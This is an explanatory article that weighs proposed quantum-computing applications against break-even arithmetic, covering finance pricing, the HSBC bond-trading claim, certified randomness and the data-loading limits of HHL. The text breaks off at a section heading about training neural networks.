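# Will quantum computers be useful? How to judge the list of proposed applications

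## What a quantum computer does, and what counts as a practical use

A quantum computer stores and processes information in quantum states, such as those of trapped ions or superconducting circuits. In the early 1980s the physicists Paul Benioff and Richard Feynman independently suggested that such a machine could outdo ordinary computers at some tasks. In 1994 the computer scientist Peter Shor found that a large enough one could break RSA, the encryption that protects bank transfers and much internet traffic. Companies and consultancies now propose using quantum computers for chemistry, materials science, optimisation, finance, machine learning and code-breaking. But *The Grand Challenge of Quantum Applications* (Babbush, King and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field for Google's quantum team, found that nobody had yet used a quantum computer to beat ordinary computers conclusively on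 a problem that matters in the real world. The proposals vary widely in quality, and judging them requires some idea of what the machine does.

### Qubits, gates and interference

A bit in a classical computer (any ordinary computer, including a supercomputer) is either 0 or 1. A qubit, its quantum counterpart, has two numbers called amplitudes, one for 0 and one for 1. An amplitude can be negative, and its square gives the probability of getting that value when someone measures, or reads, the qubit. Measurement returns 0 or 1 at random with those probabilities and wipes out the amplitudes. Several qubits together have one amplitude for every possible string of bits, so 20 qubits have about a million amplitudes, but measuring all 20 returns only 20 bits. A gate is an operation on one or two qubits that changes the amplitudes in a fixed way. A quantum program is a sequence of gates with measurements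 at the end.

A simple example uses one qubit and one kind of gate, the Hadamard gate. The gate turns a qubit that is definitely 0 into one with amplitude 1/√2 for each value, and a qubit that is definitely 1 into one with amplitude 1/√2 for 0 and −1/√2 for 1. If you apply it once to a 0 and then measure, you get 0 or 1 with equal probability. If you apply it twice without measuring in between, you always get 0. This happens because two paths lead to a final 1, one through an intermediate 0 with amplitude 1/2 and one through an intermediate 1 with amplitude −1/2, and these amplitudes cancel. The two paths to a final 0 each have amplitude 1/2, which adds up to 1. No sequence of coin flips behaves like this, because probabilities are never negative and so cannot cancel. Physicists call the effect interference, and every quantum speedup depends on it.

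A quantum computer can't try every answer at once and report the right one, though popular accounts usually give many readers that impression. In Scientific American's *What's a quantum computer good for, anyway?*, a survey from June 2026, the Oxford physicist Artur Ekert says, "Essentially it can cover all possible computational paths at the same time." That is true of the amplitudes. But suppose 20 qubits hold about a million candidate answers with equal amplitudes, and only one is right. Measuring them at this point returns one candidate at random, and the chance that it is right is about one in a million, the same as guessing.

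Grover's algorithm, the standard quantum method for search, improves those odds by interference. Each round flips the sign of the right answer's amplitude and then reflects all the amplitudes about their average. The first round roughly triples the right answer's amplitude, which makes its probability about nine in a million. After about 800 rounds the probability is close to one, and further rounds lower it again. A classical computer would need about half a million checks on average. This is a quadratic speedup, meaning that a search of N classical steps takes about √N quantum ones.

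Larger gains need a problem with a pattern that the cancellation can exploit. Shor's method turns factoring into finding the interval at which a certain sequence of numbers repeats, and the regular repetition makes paths to uninformative results cancel. Swayne (2026), in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, reported a proof of a conjecture by Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis. The proof establishes that a quantum computer can read its input exponentially fewer times than a classical computer only when the problem has structure. So when someone claims an enormous gain for an application, it is fair to ask what structure the gain comes from.

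### Errors, logical qubits and two kinds of machine

Gates on real hardware make errors. Henrik Dreyer of the quantum computer maker Quantinuum told Scientific American that the best chips in mid-2026 made slightly less than one error per 1,000 operations. At an error rate of one in 1,000, a program of 1,000 operations has about a 37 per cent chance of finishing without an error, and a program of 10,000 has almost no chance. Most of the calculations on the usual list of proposed applications need millions or billions of operations.

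The proposed solution is error correction, which spreads one reliable qubit, called a logical qubit, over many hardware elements, called physical qubits. The machine repeatedly measures joint properties of small groups of physical qubits, such as whether two neighbours agree. These checks locate errors without revealing the stored value, so they leave its amplitudes intact. By some estimates, each logical qubit needs up to 1,000 physical qubits.

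Nearly all quantum computers so far have run without full error correction and are usually called noisy machines. A fault-tolerant machine corrects its errors as it runs, so it can carry out long calculations. Announcements of "logical qubits" often describe something between the two. Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026) describes runs by Quantinuum and JPMorganChase on up to 12 logical qubits made from 97 physical ones. These runs used fault-tolerant components but did not establish fault tolerance for the whole computation. IBM's experiment with "70 logical qubits" in July 2026 detected errors but did not correct them. It discarded every run in which a check failed and, by the count in PostQuantum's *IBM Declares a "Quantum Advantage Era." The Three Papers Make Different Claims* (2026), kept 2,051 samples out of about 3.5 million. This method works for short programs,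 but hardly any runs of a long program would pass every check.

### Speedup, advantage and practical use

Lists of applications mix three claims that need quite different evidence. A speedup means that as the problem grows, the resources a quantum computer needs grow more slowly than those a classical computer needs. A quantum advantage means that a quantum computer does an actual task, at an actual size, with fewer resources than the best classical method. Babbush and colleagues distinguish the two terms this way. *A framework for quantum advantage* (Lanes, Beji and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from IBM and the quantum computer maker Pasqal, adds that someone must be able to validate the output. A practical use requires an advantage on a task whose answer somebody needs, after all the costs are counted.

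A quantum computer can offer a real speedup and still be slower in practice, as an invented example shows. A parcel depot wants the cheapest of N possible loading plans. Its classical computer prices a billion plans a second and, with no better method available, has to price them all. A fault-tolerant quantum computer running Grover's search needs only about √N steps, but error correction makes each step take a thousandth of a second. For the depot's ten billion plans, the classical computer takes ten seconds and the quantum computer takes a hundred. The two take the same time, about 17 minutes, at a trillion plans, and the quantum computer is faster only beyond that.

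If the depot grows until it has 100 trillion plans, the classical computer needs 28 hours and the quantum computer less than three. That is a quantum advantage, but it may have no practical use. If the staff have a rule of thumb that takes a minute to find a plan within one per cent of the cheapest, and their forecasts of parcel volume are off by five per cent, they have no reason to pay for the exact answer.

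Random circuit sampling is a real example of quantum advantage without practical use. The task is to run a random sequence of gates and record the outputs. The Quantum Insider's *Quantum Advantage Has Likely Been Achieved* (2026) argues that quantum computers can now do this beyond the reach of feasible classical simulation. The task has no application, and Babbush and colleagues think it is unlikely ever to have one. No one can efficiently check whether the samples are good, and they argue that an answer is not worth buying if its quality makes no detectable difference.

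News reports often blur the distinction between quantum advantage and practical use. On July 30, 2026, IBM announced three results as demonstrations of quantum advantage. Greene (2026) wrote in the Live Science article *IBM scientists claim they've achieved 'quantum advantage'* that the scientists had outpaced classical machines in "useful computations". IBM's *Researchers demonstrate quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation* describes the tasks as a variant of random circuit sampling, the behaviour of a magnetic model under repeated pulses, and the spread of information through a disordered quantum system. The last two interest physicists, but none of the three is a calculation that businesses needed.

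### The list as it is usually given

McKinsey's yearly *Quantum Technology Monitor* (2026) is a good current example of the list of proposed applications, and it puts the possible gain at up to $2.7 trillion by 2035. It lists chemicals and life sciences, where companies hope to screen drug compounds and advanced materials by simulating molecules; travel, transport and logistics, where the problem is to find good routes and schedules; and financial services, where banks test risk scenarios. It describes code-breaking as a threat that banks must prepare for. Its example of machine learning is JPMorgan Chase, which has a team developing quantum algorithms for AI, portfolio optimisation and cryptography.

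McKinsey writes that logistics companies "are adopting quantum computing to optimize processes" and that first movers are going from pilots to applications embedded in their workflows. It also says that most applications are still experimental or hybrid, meaning that a classical computer does most of the computation, and that the return on investment is hard to quantify. Both statements can be true, because a company can build a quantum step into a workflow even when a classical computer would do that step better. A count of the companies involved (McKinsey has over 300) therefore cannot show whether the quantum step is an improvement.

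### Five stages from algorithm to application

Babbush and colleagues at Google offer a finer scale with five stages. At Stage I, someone discovers a quantum algorithm in an abstract setting, as Lov Grover did with search. At Stage II, someone can produce concrete problem instances, even contrived ones, on which a quantum computer should beat the best known classical methods. An example is tensor principal component analysis, which recovers a hidden signal from a large noisy array of numbers. Its quantum algorithm has a quartic speedup (N classical steps become about the fourth root of N), and the team lists its real-world application as "unknown".

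Stage III connects the advantage to a real problem, taking all practical constraints into account. An example is Google's work with the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim on cytochrome P450, a family of enzymes that break down drugs in the body. Stage IV estimates the qubits, gates and hours the calculation would need. For breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key, the review gives about 1,400 logical qubits, a million physical qubits and a week of running time, though later estimates are lower. The review measures the length of such a calculation in Toffoli gates, which are resource-intensive on a fault-tolerant machine. The RSA attack needs about seven billion of them.

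Stage V is deployment in routine work. In December 2025 Babbush and colleagues called it "entirely prospective". The closest example they could name was certified random number generation, in which a quantum computer produces random numbers and a customer can check that they are fresh. They judged its impact limited. Progress through the stages is uneven. Shor's algorithm covered Stages I to III at once. Some algorithms for optimisation and data analysis have skipped Stage III, because they have Stage IV resource estimates but no real-world use that the Google team knows of.

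| Item on the list | What the machine would compute | Furthest stage, from the tables of Babbush and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Code-breaking | The factors of a large number, or the private key behind a public one | IV |
| Chemistry | The energy of a molecule, or how it reacts | IV |
| Materials | The same for a solid, such as a battery cathode | IV |
| Optimisation | A good solution among very many | IV, but only for special problems with no known use |
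| Machine learning | Patterns in data | IV, but only for special problems with no known use |
| Finance | Prices and risks averaged over many scenarios | No entry |

The tables omit finance because they exclude applications with only a quadratic speedup, and the usual finance proposals offer nothing larger. The Google team expects any practical advantage in the next two decades to require more than a quadratic speedup.

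Several announcements in 2026 sound like Stage V. TechTarget (2026) reported that Boeing and the insurer Allstate presented "real-world quantum usage" at an IBM conference in Boston. The Australian company Silicon Quantum Computing says that its quantum-assisted processor cut the training of network-monitoring models at the telecoms firm Telstra from three weeks to two days. This is the most concrete claim, and it would matter a lot if the speedup held up against a well-tuned classical method. But the reported comparison is with Telstra's standard training. The processor uses a variant of a classical technique called reservoir computing, so a fair test would compare it with the classical version.

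IBM's own timetable is stronger evidence. *IBM Quantum and the race to make scientific advantage useful to industry* (Vellante, 2026) reports from the company's November developer conference that Jay Gambetta, IBM's quantum leader, set "industry impact" by 2028 as the next milestone. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, expects a measurable effect on the company's results in 2028 or 2029, according to The Quantum Insider's *IBM CEO Expects Quantum Computing to Drive Revenue by 2020s* (2026). Few firms have a better motive to announce a deployed advantage, yet IBM still describes it as a future goal. Stage V was very probably still empty in early December 2026.

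### Who expects what

IBM takes the most optimistic position, that noisy machines are already useful or soon will be. A May 2026 update to its *The dawn of quantum advantage* (2025) credits IBM's partners with proving that "useful quantum is here, now". A more cautious camp expects practical use only from fault-tolerant machines and only in a few fields. Matthias Troyer of Microsoft told Gent, in *Quantum Computing’s Hard, Cold Reality Check* (December 2023), that quantum computers will excel only on problems with little data and an exponential speedup. Philipp Harbach of the drug maker Merck KGaA told Gent that his group expected no significant effect on industry before fault tolerance. Outright doubters include the mathematician Gil Kalai, who argues that fault tolerance is out of reach.

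The philosopher Amit Hagar argued in July 2026 that the programs a noisy quantum computer can run accurately are the same ones that classical methods can compress. Aaronson replied in *NISQ and quantum supremacy did not fail* that simulating deep random programs on about 100 qubits still looks hopeless for any classical method, so the advantage is real. The two largely agree about practical use. Aaronson wrote in the same discussion that commercial usefulness "simply isn't there yet at all", and both see fault tolerance as the goal.

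The size of the speedup is the natural first check on a list of proposed applications, because arithmetic alone can rule some of them out, and finance is the most likely to fail. The next check is how easily data can get into the machine and answers can get out, which matters most for machine learning. For optimisation, the main question is how a quantum computer compares with classical methods that work well but carry no guarantee. In chemistry, it is whether ordinary computers already do the job, and in materials science, whether a simplified model is close enough to a real solid. The applications that remain still raise questions about the results of experiments on existing machines, the size and likely date of the machine they need, and whether the answer is worth its cost. Earlier lists and forecasts then give some measure of how often the people who made them were right.

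## How large a speedup must be: finance as the test case

Banks spend much of their computing time simulating possible futures for the market and averaging the results, either to price a complicated contract or to measure how much a portfolio could lose. The main quantum proposal for finance is to speed up this averaging with amplitude estimation, a method closely related to Grover's search algorithm. Both methods offer a quadratic speedup.

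### Why the gain is only a square root

Grover's algorithm finds one right answer among N candidates in about 0.79√N rounds. The square root arises because probability is amplitude squared. The right answer starts with an amplitude of 1/√N, and each early round adds about 2/√N to it. After k early rounds, the chance of success is therefore about 4k²/N, compared with k/N after k classical checks.

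In the 1990s Charles Bennett, Ethan Bernstein, Gilles Brassard and Umesh Vazirani proved that if a yes-or-no check is the only way to recognise the right answer among N candidates, any quantum algorithm needs at least on the order of √N checks to find it.

Amplitude estimation uses the same rounds to estimate a probability. The review *Quantum Computing for Financial Transformation* (2026) credits it to Brassard, Peter Høyer, Michele Mosca and Alain Tapp. Suppose a quantum program ends by setting one qubit, the flag, which reads 1 with some unknown probability. The obvious way to estimate that probability is to run the program many times and take the fraction of runs in which the flag reads 1. The error of this method, Monte Carlo sampling, falls as one over the square root of the number of runs, so ten times the precision takes 100 times as many runs.

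Amplitude estimation adds Grover rounds before the measurement. Each round runs the program backwards and then forwards, with a sign flip before each pass. If the flag's probability is sin²θ, then k rounds change it to sin²((2k+1)θ), which magnifies small differences. To tell a probability of 1 per cent from one of 1.2 per cent, direct counting needs about 10,000 runs to bring the typical error down to half the gap. After four rounds the two probabilities become about 62 and 70 per cent, and about 140 runs separate them equally well. Each of these runs uses the program nine times, for a total of about 1,300 uses.

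Magnifying by a factor of m makes each run m times longer and cuts the number of runs by m², so the total work falls by a factor of m. If you magnify as far as the target precision requires, the error falls as one over the number of uses.

Amplitude estimation gives a quadratic speedup only if its long runs finish without errors. *A Noise-Aware Quantum Algorithm for Credit Valuation Adjustments on Real Quantum Hardware* (2026) reports a test on a small version of a bank calculation, the price correction for the risk that a trading partner defaults. Without noise, the error of the best method fell as the number of uses to the power −0.96, close to the ideal −1, compared with −0.51 for ordinary sampling. With hardware noise, the exponent was −0.68 for the same method and −0.25 for another version of amplitude estimation, worse than ordinary sampling. The full speedup therefore needs a fault-tolerant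 machine, whose gates are slow.

### Where the two machines break even

Suppose a quantum computer must evaluate a function M times, and each evaluation takes time tQ. With a quadratic speedup, a classical computer needs M² evaluations, each of which takes time tC. The two computers break even when M × tQ = M² × tC, which gives M = tQ/tC and a running time of tQ²/tC. For a speedup of degree d (3 for cubic, 4 for quartic), they break even at M = (tQ/tC)^(1/(d−1)), and the running time is M × tQ.

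Suppose a classical computer with many processors completes one evaluation per nanosecond, while a quantum evaluation needs 10,000 Toffoli gates at 10 microseconds each, or 0.1 second. The classical computer then completes evaluations 10⁸ times as fast. With a quadratic speedup, the quantum computer catches up after 10⁸ evaluations, when the classical computer has made 10¹⁶ and both have run for 10⁷ seconds, about four months. With a quartic speedup, it catches up after 464 evaluations, in about 46 seconds. The table shows how the break-even time changes with the hardware.

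| Case | Quadratic | Cubic | Quartic |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 116 days | 17 minutes | 46 seconds |
| Quantum gates 10 times faster | 28 hours | 32 seconds | 2 seconds |
| 1,000 times more classical hardware | 320 years | 9 hours | 8 minutes |
| Both changes | 3 years | 17 minutes | 22 seconds |

With a quadratic speedup, the break-even time depends on the square of tQ, so gates ten times faster cut it a hundredfold. Classical speed enters only to the first power, but it is much easier to increase because search and averaging can be split across thousands of processors with almost no loss. Quantum computers gain less from splitting the work. If 100 of them each search a hundredth of the candidates, each needs a tenth of the rounds, so the job finishes only ten times sooner.

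### The rule and its limits

The rule that practical applications need more than a quadratic speedup comes largely from two papers that did this arithmetic with realistic hardware assumptions. In *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage*, Babbush, McClean and colleagues (2020) assumed 170 microseconds per Toffoli gate, a figure for superconducting qubits with the best-studied error-correcting code. They started with an evaluation of only 100 Toffoli gates, which they doubted would be enough for any interesting problem. The quantum computer would break even with a single classical core after 2.4 hours, and with 3,000 cores after about a year.

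They also tried a real example, simulated annealing, which searches for good solutions to an optimisation problem by making random changes. With a quadratic speedup, the quantum computer would break even with a single classical core after 320 days, and with a classical computer made a million times faster by parallel processing after 880,000 years. A quartic speedup, which nobody expects for this problem, would cut the 880,000 years to about five hours.

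In *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023) calculated how much work each evaluation could contain if a quantum computer were to beat one classical chip within a million seconds (about 12 days). They assumed a future machine with 10,000 logical qubits, 10-microsecond gates and perfect connections between qubits. With a quadratic speedup, each evaluation could contain only 0.2 of a 16-bit multiplication, so no calculation is small enough. A cubic speedup allowed about 46,000 multiplications and a quartic one 2.8 million. They listed faster Monte Carlo simulation by quantum walks, a relative of Grover's method, among the applications unlikely to give a practical advantage.

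These results depend on the hardware. Babbush and colleagues found in 2020 that with Toffoli gates 100 times faster, the annealing example would still take 32 days to beat a classical computer with thousandfold parallelism. But they could not rule out a quadratic advantage for some other algorithms, and they said the prospects improve if the classical calculation is hard to run in parallel. Hoefler and colleagues claim that their conclusions would hold even if the hardware improved by several orders of magnitude, which seems too strong. In their formula, the work allowed per evaluation grows with the square of the gate speed, so gates 100 times faster would allow about 2,000 multiplications, enough for some real calculations. The quantum computer would still take 12 days to match one classical chip.

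Other estimates mostly agree. *Quantum algorithm for credit valuation adjustments* (2021) gets somewhat better numbers from improved circuits but still concludes that a quadratic speedup is unlikely to give an advantage on a modest fault-tolerant machine. Aaronson wrote under his blog post *HSBC unleashes yet another “qombie”* (2025) that he expects Grover's algorithm to become worthwhile once there are trillions of candidates or so. The US workshop report *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* (2025) warns that overheads can push the break-even point well past the problem sizes anyone needs to solve. Finance is a good test of this because banks know what precision they need and how long they can wait.

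### What it would take to price a derivative

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price of something else, such as a share. The usual test case is the autocallable, which pays a fixed amount and ends early if the shares are above a set level on certain dates. The holder can lose money if a share has fallen through a lower barrier. Because the payoff depends on the whole path of prices, banks price the contract by simulating many paths and averaging the payoffs. Quantum computers offer little for simpler contracts. Herman, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum Speedups for Derivative Pricing Beyond Black-Scholes*, explain that when a contract covers only a few assets and has a simple payoff, classical numerical methods reach high precision without sampling.

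Chakrabarti, Krishnakumar and colleagues (2020), in *A Threshold for Quantum Advantage in Derivative Pricing*, a team from Goldman Sachs, IBM and the University of Maryland, gave the first complete resource estimate. Their method has four steps:

1. Prepare a quantum state in which every possible price path has an amplitude equal to the square root of its probability.
2. Compute the payoff for all the paths at once.
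3. Rotate a flag qubit so that, for each path, its chance of reading 1 equals that path's payoff on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. Use amplitude estimation to find the overall probability that the flag reads 1. This is the average payoff, and rescaling it gives the price.

The first three steps put the exact answer into the amplitudes in a single pass. Step 4 takes nearly all the running time because an amplitude cannot be measured directly, so amplitude estimation has to repeat the other steps thousands of times.

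For an autocallable on three assets with 20 dates, the team estimated that pricing would take 8,000 logical qubits and 12 billion T gates. (A T gate is a demanding operation that resource estimates count in much the same way as Toffoli gates.) Loading the paths was the hard part, and one earlier method would have needed more than 10⁴³ T gates. Many T gates can run side by side, so the calculation has 54 million successive layers. A classical computer prices the same contract in about one second, so to match it the quantum computer would have to run about 50 million layers per second, or 50 megahertz (MHz). The paper gives 10 MHz in its discussion, but *Towards Quantum Advantage in Financial Market Risk using Quantum Gradient Algorithms* (2021) uses 50 MHz, which fits the arithmetic.

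In *Derivative Pricing using Quantum Signal Processing* (2023), Stamatopoulos and Zeng of Goldman Sachs avoided most of the arithmetic in step 2 by encoding the payoff directly in an amplitude. That arithmetic had turned out to need more computing resources than estimated in 2020, once programmers wrote the circuits out in full.

| Estimate for the same autocallable | Logical qubits | T gates | Speed needed to match one second |
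|---|---|---|---|
| Chakrabarti and colleagues | 8,000 | 12 billion | about 50 MHz |
| Older arithmetic, circuits written out | 19,200 | about 38 billion | 207 MHz |
| Stamatopoulos and Zeng | 4,700 | 2.4 billion | 45 MHz |

Fault-tolerant machines will probably be much slower than this. In *The Fast for the Curious*, a study from Amazon's quantum centre, McArdle, Dalzell and colleagues (2025) expect current designs to run at between a thousand and a million logical operations per second. Even the top of that range is 45 times too slow.

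A bank could also ask for a more precise price, which favours the quantum computer. At 10 microseconds per layer, the 45 million layers of Stamatopoulos and Zeng's method take 450 seconds, while the classical computer takes one second. Cutting the error by a factor of ten makes the quantum calculation ten times longer and the classical one 100 times longer. The two would therefore take equally long, more than two days, at an error 450 times smaller, which is about two parts in a million on the 0-to-1 payoff scale. Nobody knows future volatility (how much prices will swing) nearly that well, so the extra precision would be wasted.

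Risk calculations look somewhat better. Banks also need to know how sensitive each price is to market conditions, and traders call these sensitivities greeks. A quantum method for computing gradients reduces the required speed to about 7 MHz, according to *Towards Quantum Advantage in Financial Market Risk*. That is still above the expected range, and the simulations supporting the estimate covered at most four sensitivities.

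Work from 2025 and 2026 has improved parts of the calculation without changing the result:

- **Total cost.** McArdle and colleagues estimate 29 million physical qubits and 3.7 days for one options-pricing run if the machine applies its costly gates one after another.
- **Payoff arithmetic.** Sharma and Lau (2026), in *Reducing the arithmetic cost of quantum derivative pricing with language-model circuit design*, had AI agents design circuits for the payoff step. The product of gate count and qubit count fell by a factor of 2.4 to 5.5 compared with strong existing circuits. Their cheapest autocallable circuit uses 5,075 Toffoli gates. Amplitude estimation needs about 5,700 rounds at the precision above, and each round runs the circuit at least twice, once forwards and once backwards. That takes nearly ten minutes at 10 microseconds per gate, before counting the cost of loading the paths.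 The best designs also need refitting when volatilities and correlations change.
- **Fewer qubits.** *Quantum Counterparty Credit Risk* (2026) gives an estimate of only about 300 logical qubits for a year of weekly exposures to a trading partner, but the calculation still has nearly 100 million layers. At 10 microseconds each, that is about 17 minutes.
- **Realistic markets.** Earlier proofs of a complete quadratic speedup covered only a simple model with constant volatility. Herman and colleagues, from JPMorganChase and MIT, extended them to models in which interest rates and volatility vary. The speedup is still quadratic.

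Herman and colleagues also write that banks would like to reprice contracts using live market data. Large institutions reprice millions of contracts overnight in batches, because live repricing takes too much computing. A quantum computer that needs minutes or days for one contract doesn't make live repricing possible.

### Whether finance has anything larger to offer

An algorithm with a bigger speedup would change this picture. *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages*, published by Kammerlander, O'Brien and colleagues in October 2026, lists problems with such speedups for specialists in other fields. It describes each problem and the conditions under which the speedup holds, so that a chemist or an engineer can check whether a real task fits.

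A problem qualifies if there is good evidence that the running time of the best known classical algorithm grows faster than the square of the quantum algorithm's running time. The editors leave out quadratic speedups because these are unlikely to overcome the overheads of early fault-tolerant machines. They compare actual running times, so they also exclude speedups that rely on an idealised black box nobody knows how to build. They favour problems whose answers can be checked efficiently.

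None of the roughly two dozen entries is a finance problem, although two of the authors work at JPMorganChase and one of them, Shouvanik Chakrabarti, also co-wrote the 2020 pricing estimate. The entry closest to finance covers linear differential equations, because the probabilities of future prices obey such equations. But Herman and colleagues examined that approach for Monte Carlo pricing and found theoretical barriers to any speedup. Portfolio selection, the other common finance proposal, is an optimisation problem and depends mostly on heuristics.

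### The HSBC bond-trading result

Some finance claims don't involve a speedup. HSBC (2025) announced in September that a trial with IBM had improved predictions in bond trading by up to 34 per cent. The trial predicted whether a customer who asks several dealers for a price will accept the bank's quote. In HSBC's 2025 video about the trial, the bank's Philip Intallura said that HSBC could not replicate the result "using classical computing alone". IBM's shares rose 5 per cent on the day of the announcement, according to Global Trading's *Experts pour cold water on HSBC quantum computing 'breakthrough'* (2025).

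In *Enhanced fill probability estimates in institutional algorithmic bond trading*, Ciceri, Cottrell and colleagues (2025) sampled requests from a set of 143,912 that customers made over 69 trading days. For each sampled request, they encoded 216 numbers about the bond and the market into a circuit of 109 qubits on an IBM machine. They then measured 327 properties of the qubits and gave the measurements, instead of the original data, to four ordinary machine-learning models. Each model's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen accepted quote above a randomly chosen rejected one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

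| Data given to the models | Typical score |
|---|---|
| Original data | 0.63 |
| Quantum circuit, simulated without noise | 0.60 |
| Shorter circuit on the IBM machine | 0.75 |
| Longer circuit on the IBM machine | 0.97 |

The "34 per cent" is the gap between 0.97 and 0.63. The improvement appears only on the noisy machine, and it grows with the amount of noise. Aaronson considered this close to an admission that the gain has nothing to do with quantum computation. He also suspected selection bias, since a team that tried many quantum methods and found them worse would probably not publish. The paper qualifies the result more openly than the announcement does, and describes the size of the improvement as something that "seems questionable and cannot be explained in detail".

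The team's own follow-up tests are the strongest evidence against a quantum explanation. When the team replaced operations between pairs of qubits with idle time of the same length, the results were comparable, so interactions between qubits can't explain the gain. Without those interactions, the qubits are easy to simulate on a laptop. The team also fed the machine 16,000 identical inputs and saw its outputs drift during the run, and they could not exclude an effect from the order in which the circuits ran. One ordinary explanation, which nobody has shown to be true, is that this order was related to the outcomes, so the drift gave the models information about them.

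In the result's favour, it came out nearly the same on two other IBM processors, and adding artificial noise to the simulation did not reproduce it. A commenter on Aaronson's post argued that useful noise is useful whatever its source. Aaronson replied that, if so, a systematic search would have found the same benefit in noise that has nothing to do with quantum mechanics. The data scientist Morten Hagen similarly told Global Trading that a standard statistical technique, which resamples the data and shrinks some values towards zero, might have the same effect. Testing that technique on the same data would be easy and would help settle the matter. American Banker's *HSBC claims quantum edge in bond market* (2025) reported that the trial involved no live trades, so there is no trading record to weigh against these doubts.

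### Certified random numbers

Another bank project, by contrast, has a very large quantum advantage but little demand. In March 2025 JPMorganChase, Quantinuum and several partners reported producing certified random numbers with a scheme Aaronson proposed in 2018. The scheme lets a customer get random numbers from a supplier the customer doesn't trust. A buyer of ordinary random numbers can't tell whether the supplier generated them years ago and kept a copy.

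The scheme uses random circuit sampling as a test. The customer generates circuits from a short random seed, sends them to a quantum computer over the internet and demands samples back within seconds. A cheat would have to simulate each circuit on classical computers, which takes far longer. The customer later checks some of the samples with a supercomputer. If they score well enough, they must have come from fresh quantum measurements, which are random. The experiment used a 56-qubit Quantinuum machine and certified 71,313 random bits, about nine kilobytes, under certain assumptions about a cheat's computing power.

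The break-even calculation is no obstacle here, because the classical computation needed to simulate such circuits grows exponentially with their size. The difficulty is checking the output, since the customer has to run the same simulation that is too slow for a cheat. The 2025 experiment used several supercomputers for this. Larger circuits would be harder to fake but also harder to check. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) lists random numbers that classical computers can certify among the early practical advantages, but puts the expected requirement at between a million and a billion quantum operations, compared with a few thousand in recent random circuit sampling experiments.

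There is also little demand. A company that trusts its own equipment can buy a cheap chip that generates random numbers, so the service mainly suits people who must prove to others that they did not choose the numbers, such as lottery operators. This fits the limited impact that Babbush and colleagues noted. *Has quantum advantage been achieved?* (2026) argues that it has, but goes further than they do on impact, stating that none of the advantage experiments so far bears on a scientific, commercial or social problem beyond demonstrating advantage itself.

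## Getting data in and answers out: linear equations and machine learning

Finance fails the break-even test because its speedup is only quadratic. Many machine-learning proposals come with exponential speedups, which would pass easily if they held up in practice. A large share of them build on HHL, a 2009 quantum algorithm for linear equations named after its inventors' initials. *The vast world of quantum advantage* (2025) credits it with inspiring hundreds of other algorithms. These algorithms are usually weakest at loading ordinary data into the quantum computer and getting an ordinary answer out.

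### What HHL does

A system of linear equations, written Ax = b, consists of a table of coefficients A (a matrix), a list of known numbers b and a list of unknowns x. Fitting a model to data often comes down to solving one. With N unknowns, a classical computer needs at least about N steps, because writing out x already takes that many. Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd (2008), in *Quantum algorithm for linear systems of equations*, described a method whose running time grows only as the logarithm of N:

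1. Store b in the amplitudes of a quantum state. A million numbers fit into 20 qubits.
2. Split the state into the eigenvectors of A, which are the lists that A merely stretches or shrinks. A routine called phase estimation does this and writes each stretching factor, or eigenvalue, into extra qubits.
3. Rotate a flag qubit so that its amplitude for 1 is proportional to one over the eigenvalue. This reverses the stretching, which solves the equations.
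4. Undo the phase estimation and measure the flag. If it reads 1, the remaining qubits hold x in their amplitudes. If it reads 0, start again.

For example, the equations 0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ = 1 and 0.25x₁ + 0.75x₂ = 0 have the solution x₁ = 1.5 and x₂ = −0.5. The eigenvectors are (1, 1), with eigenvalue 1, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue 0.5, and b contains equal amounts of both. Step 3 doubles the share of (1, −1) relative to (1, 1), and the flag reads 1 five times in eight. When it does, the output qubit has amplitudes in the ratio 3 to −1. Measuring that qubit gives "first unknown" 90 per cent of the time and "second unknown" 10 per cent. After many runs, you can tell that the first unknown is three times the size of the second, but this measurement does not show the minus sign.

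HHL therefore returns a quantum state, not a list of solution values. Reading out all N values takes at least N runs, which cancels the speedup. The state is useful when someone wants a summary of the solution, such as the total weight of one group of unknowns. *New Developments in Quantum Algorithms* (2010) gives an example in which every value is 1 or −1 and the state lets you estimate what fraction are −1.

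### The conditions on the input and output

*Quantum Statistical Inference* (2018) summarises Aaronson's four conditions for an exponential speedup. The list b must load quickly, the matrix must be sparse (few non-zero entries per row), its condition number must be low, and the user must need only a few output numbers. The condition number, κ, is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. When κ is high, small errors in b can become large errors in x.

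A large condition number, κ, can by itself make HHL slower than a classical method. HHL's running time grows as log(N) × s²κ²/ε, where N is the number of unknowns, s is the number of non-zero entries per row and ε is the error. A standard classical method, conjugate gradients, takes about N × s√κ × log(1/ε) steps when all the eigenvalues are positive. For a million unknowns with s = 10, κ = 1,000 and a 1 per cent error, these formulas give 200 billion steps for HHL and 1.5 billion for the classical method, ignoring constant factors. The running times of later quantum algorithms grow with κ instead of κ², and Kammerlander and colleagues describe one whose running time depends on an effective condition number, which can be much smaller. They still call the restrictions on a possible advantage "very limiting".

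Loading the data can cancel the speedup even when the equations are easy. Suppose a grid operator has a million meter readings with no pattern and wants one number, the heat lost in one district, to within 1 per cent. With s = 10 and κ = 100, a classical computer using conjugate gradients needs about 500 million multiplications, which take half a second at a billion per second. A quantum computer can hold the readings in 20 qubits, but each gate has only a few adjustable settings, so a circuit that stores a million unrelated values needs about a million gates. At 10 microseconds per gate, loading alone takes 10 seconds.

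Measurement destroys the state, so every run has to load the readings again. An estimate to within 1 per cent takes about 10,000 runs, or 28 hours. Amplitude estimation would reduce this to a few hundred loads, which would still take about an hour. A bigger grid doesn't help, because doubling the number of meters doubles both the loading time and the classical running time.

Many proposals avoid this loading time by assuming a quantum random access memory (QRAM), which would hold the data and deliver it in superposition in about log N time. Nobody has built a large one. *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, 2026) points out that the classical processors needed to run a QRAM could often solve the original problem directly.

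### The full cost of training a neural network

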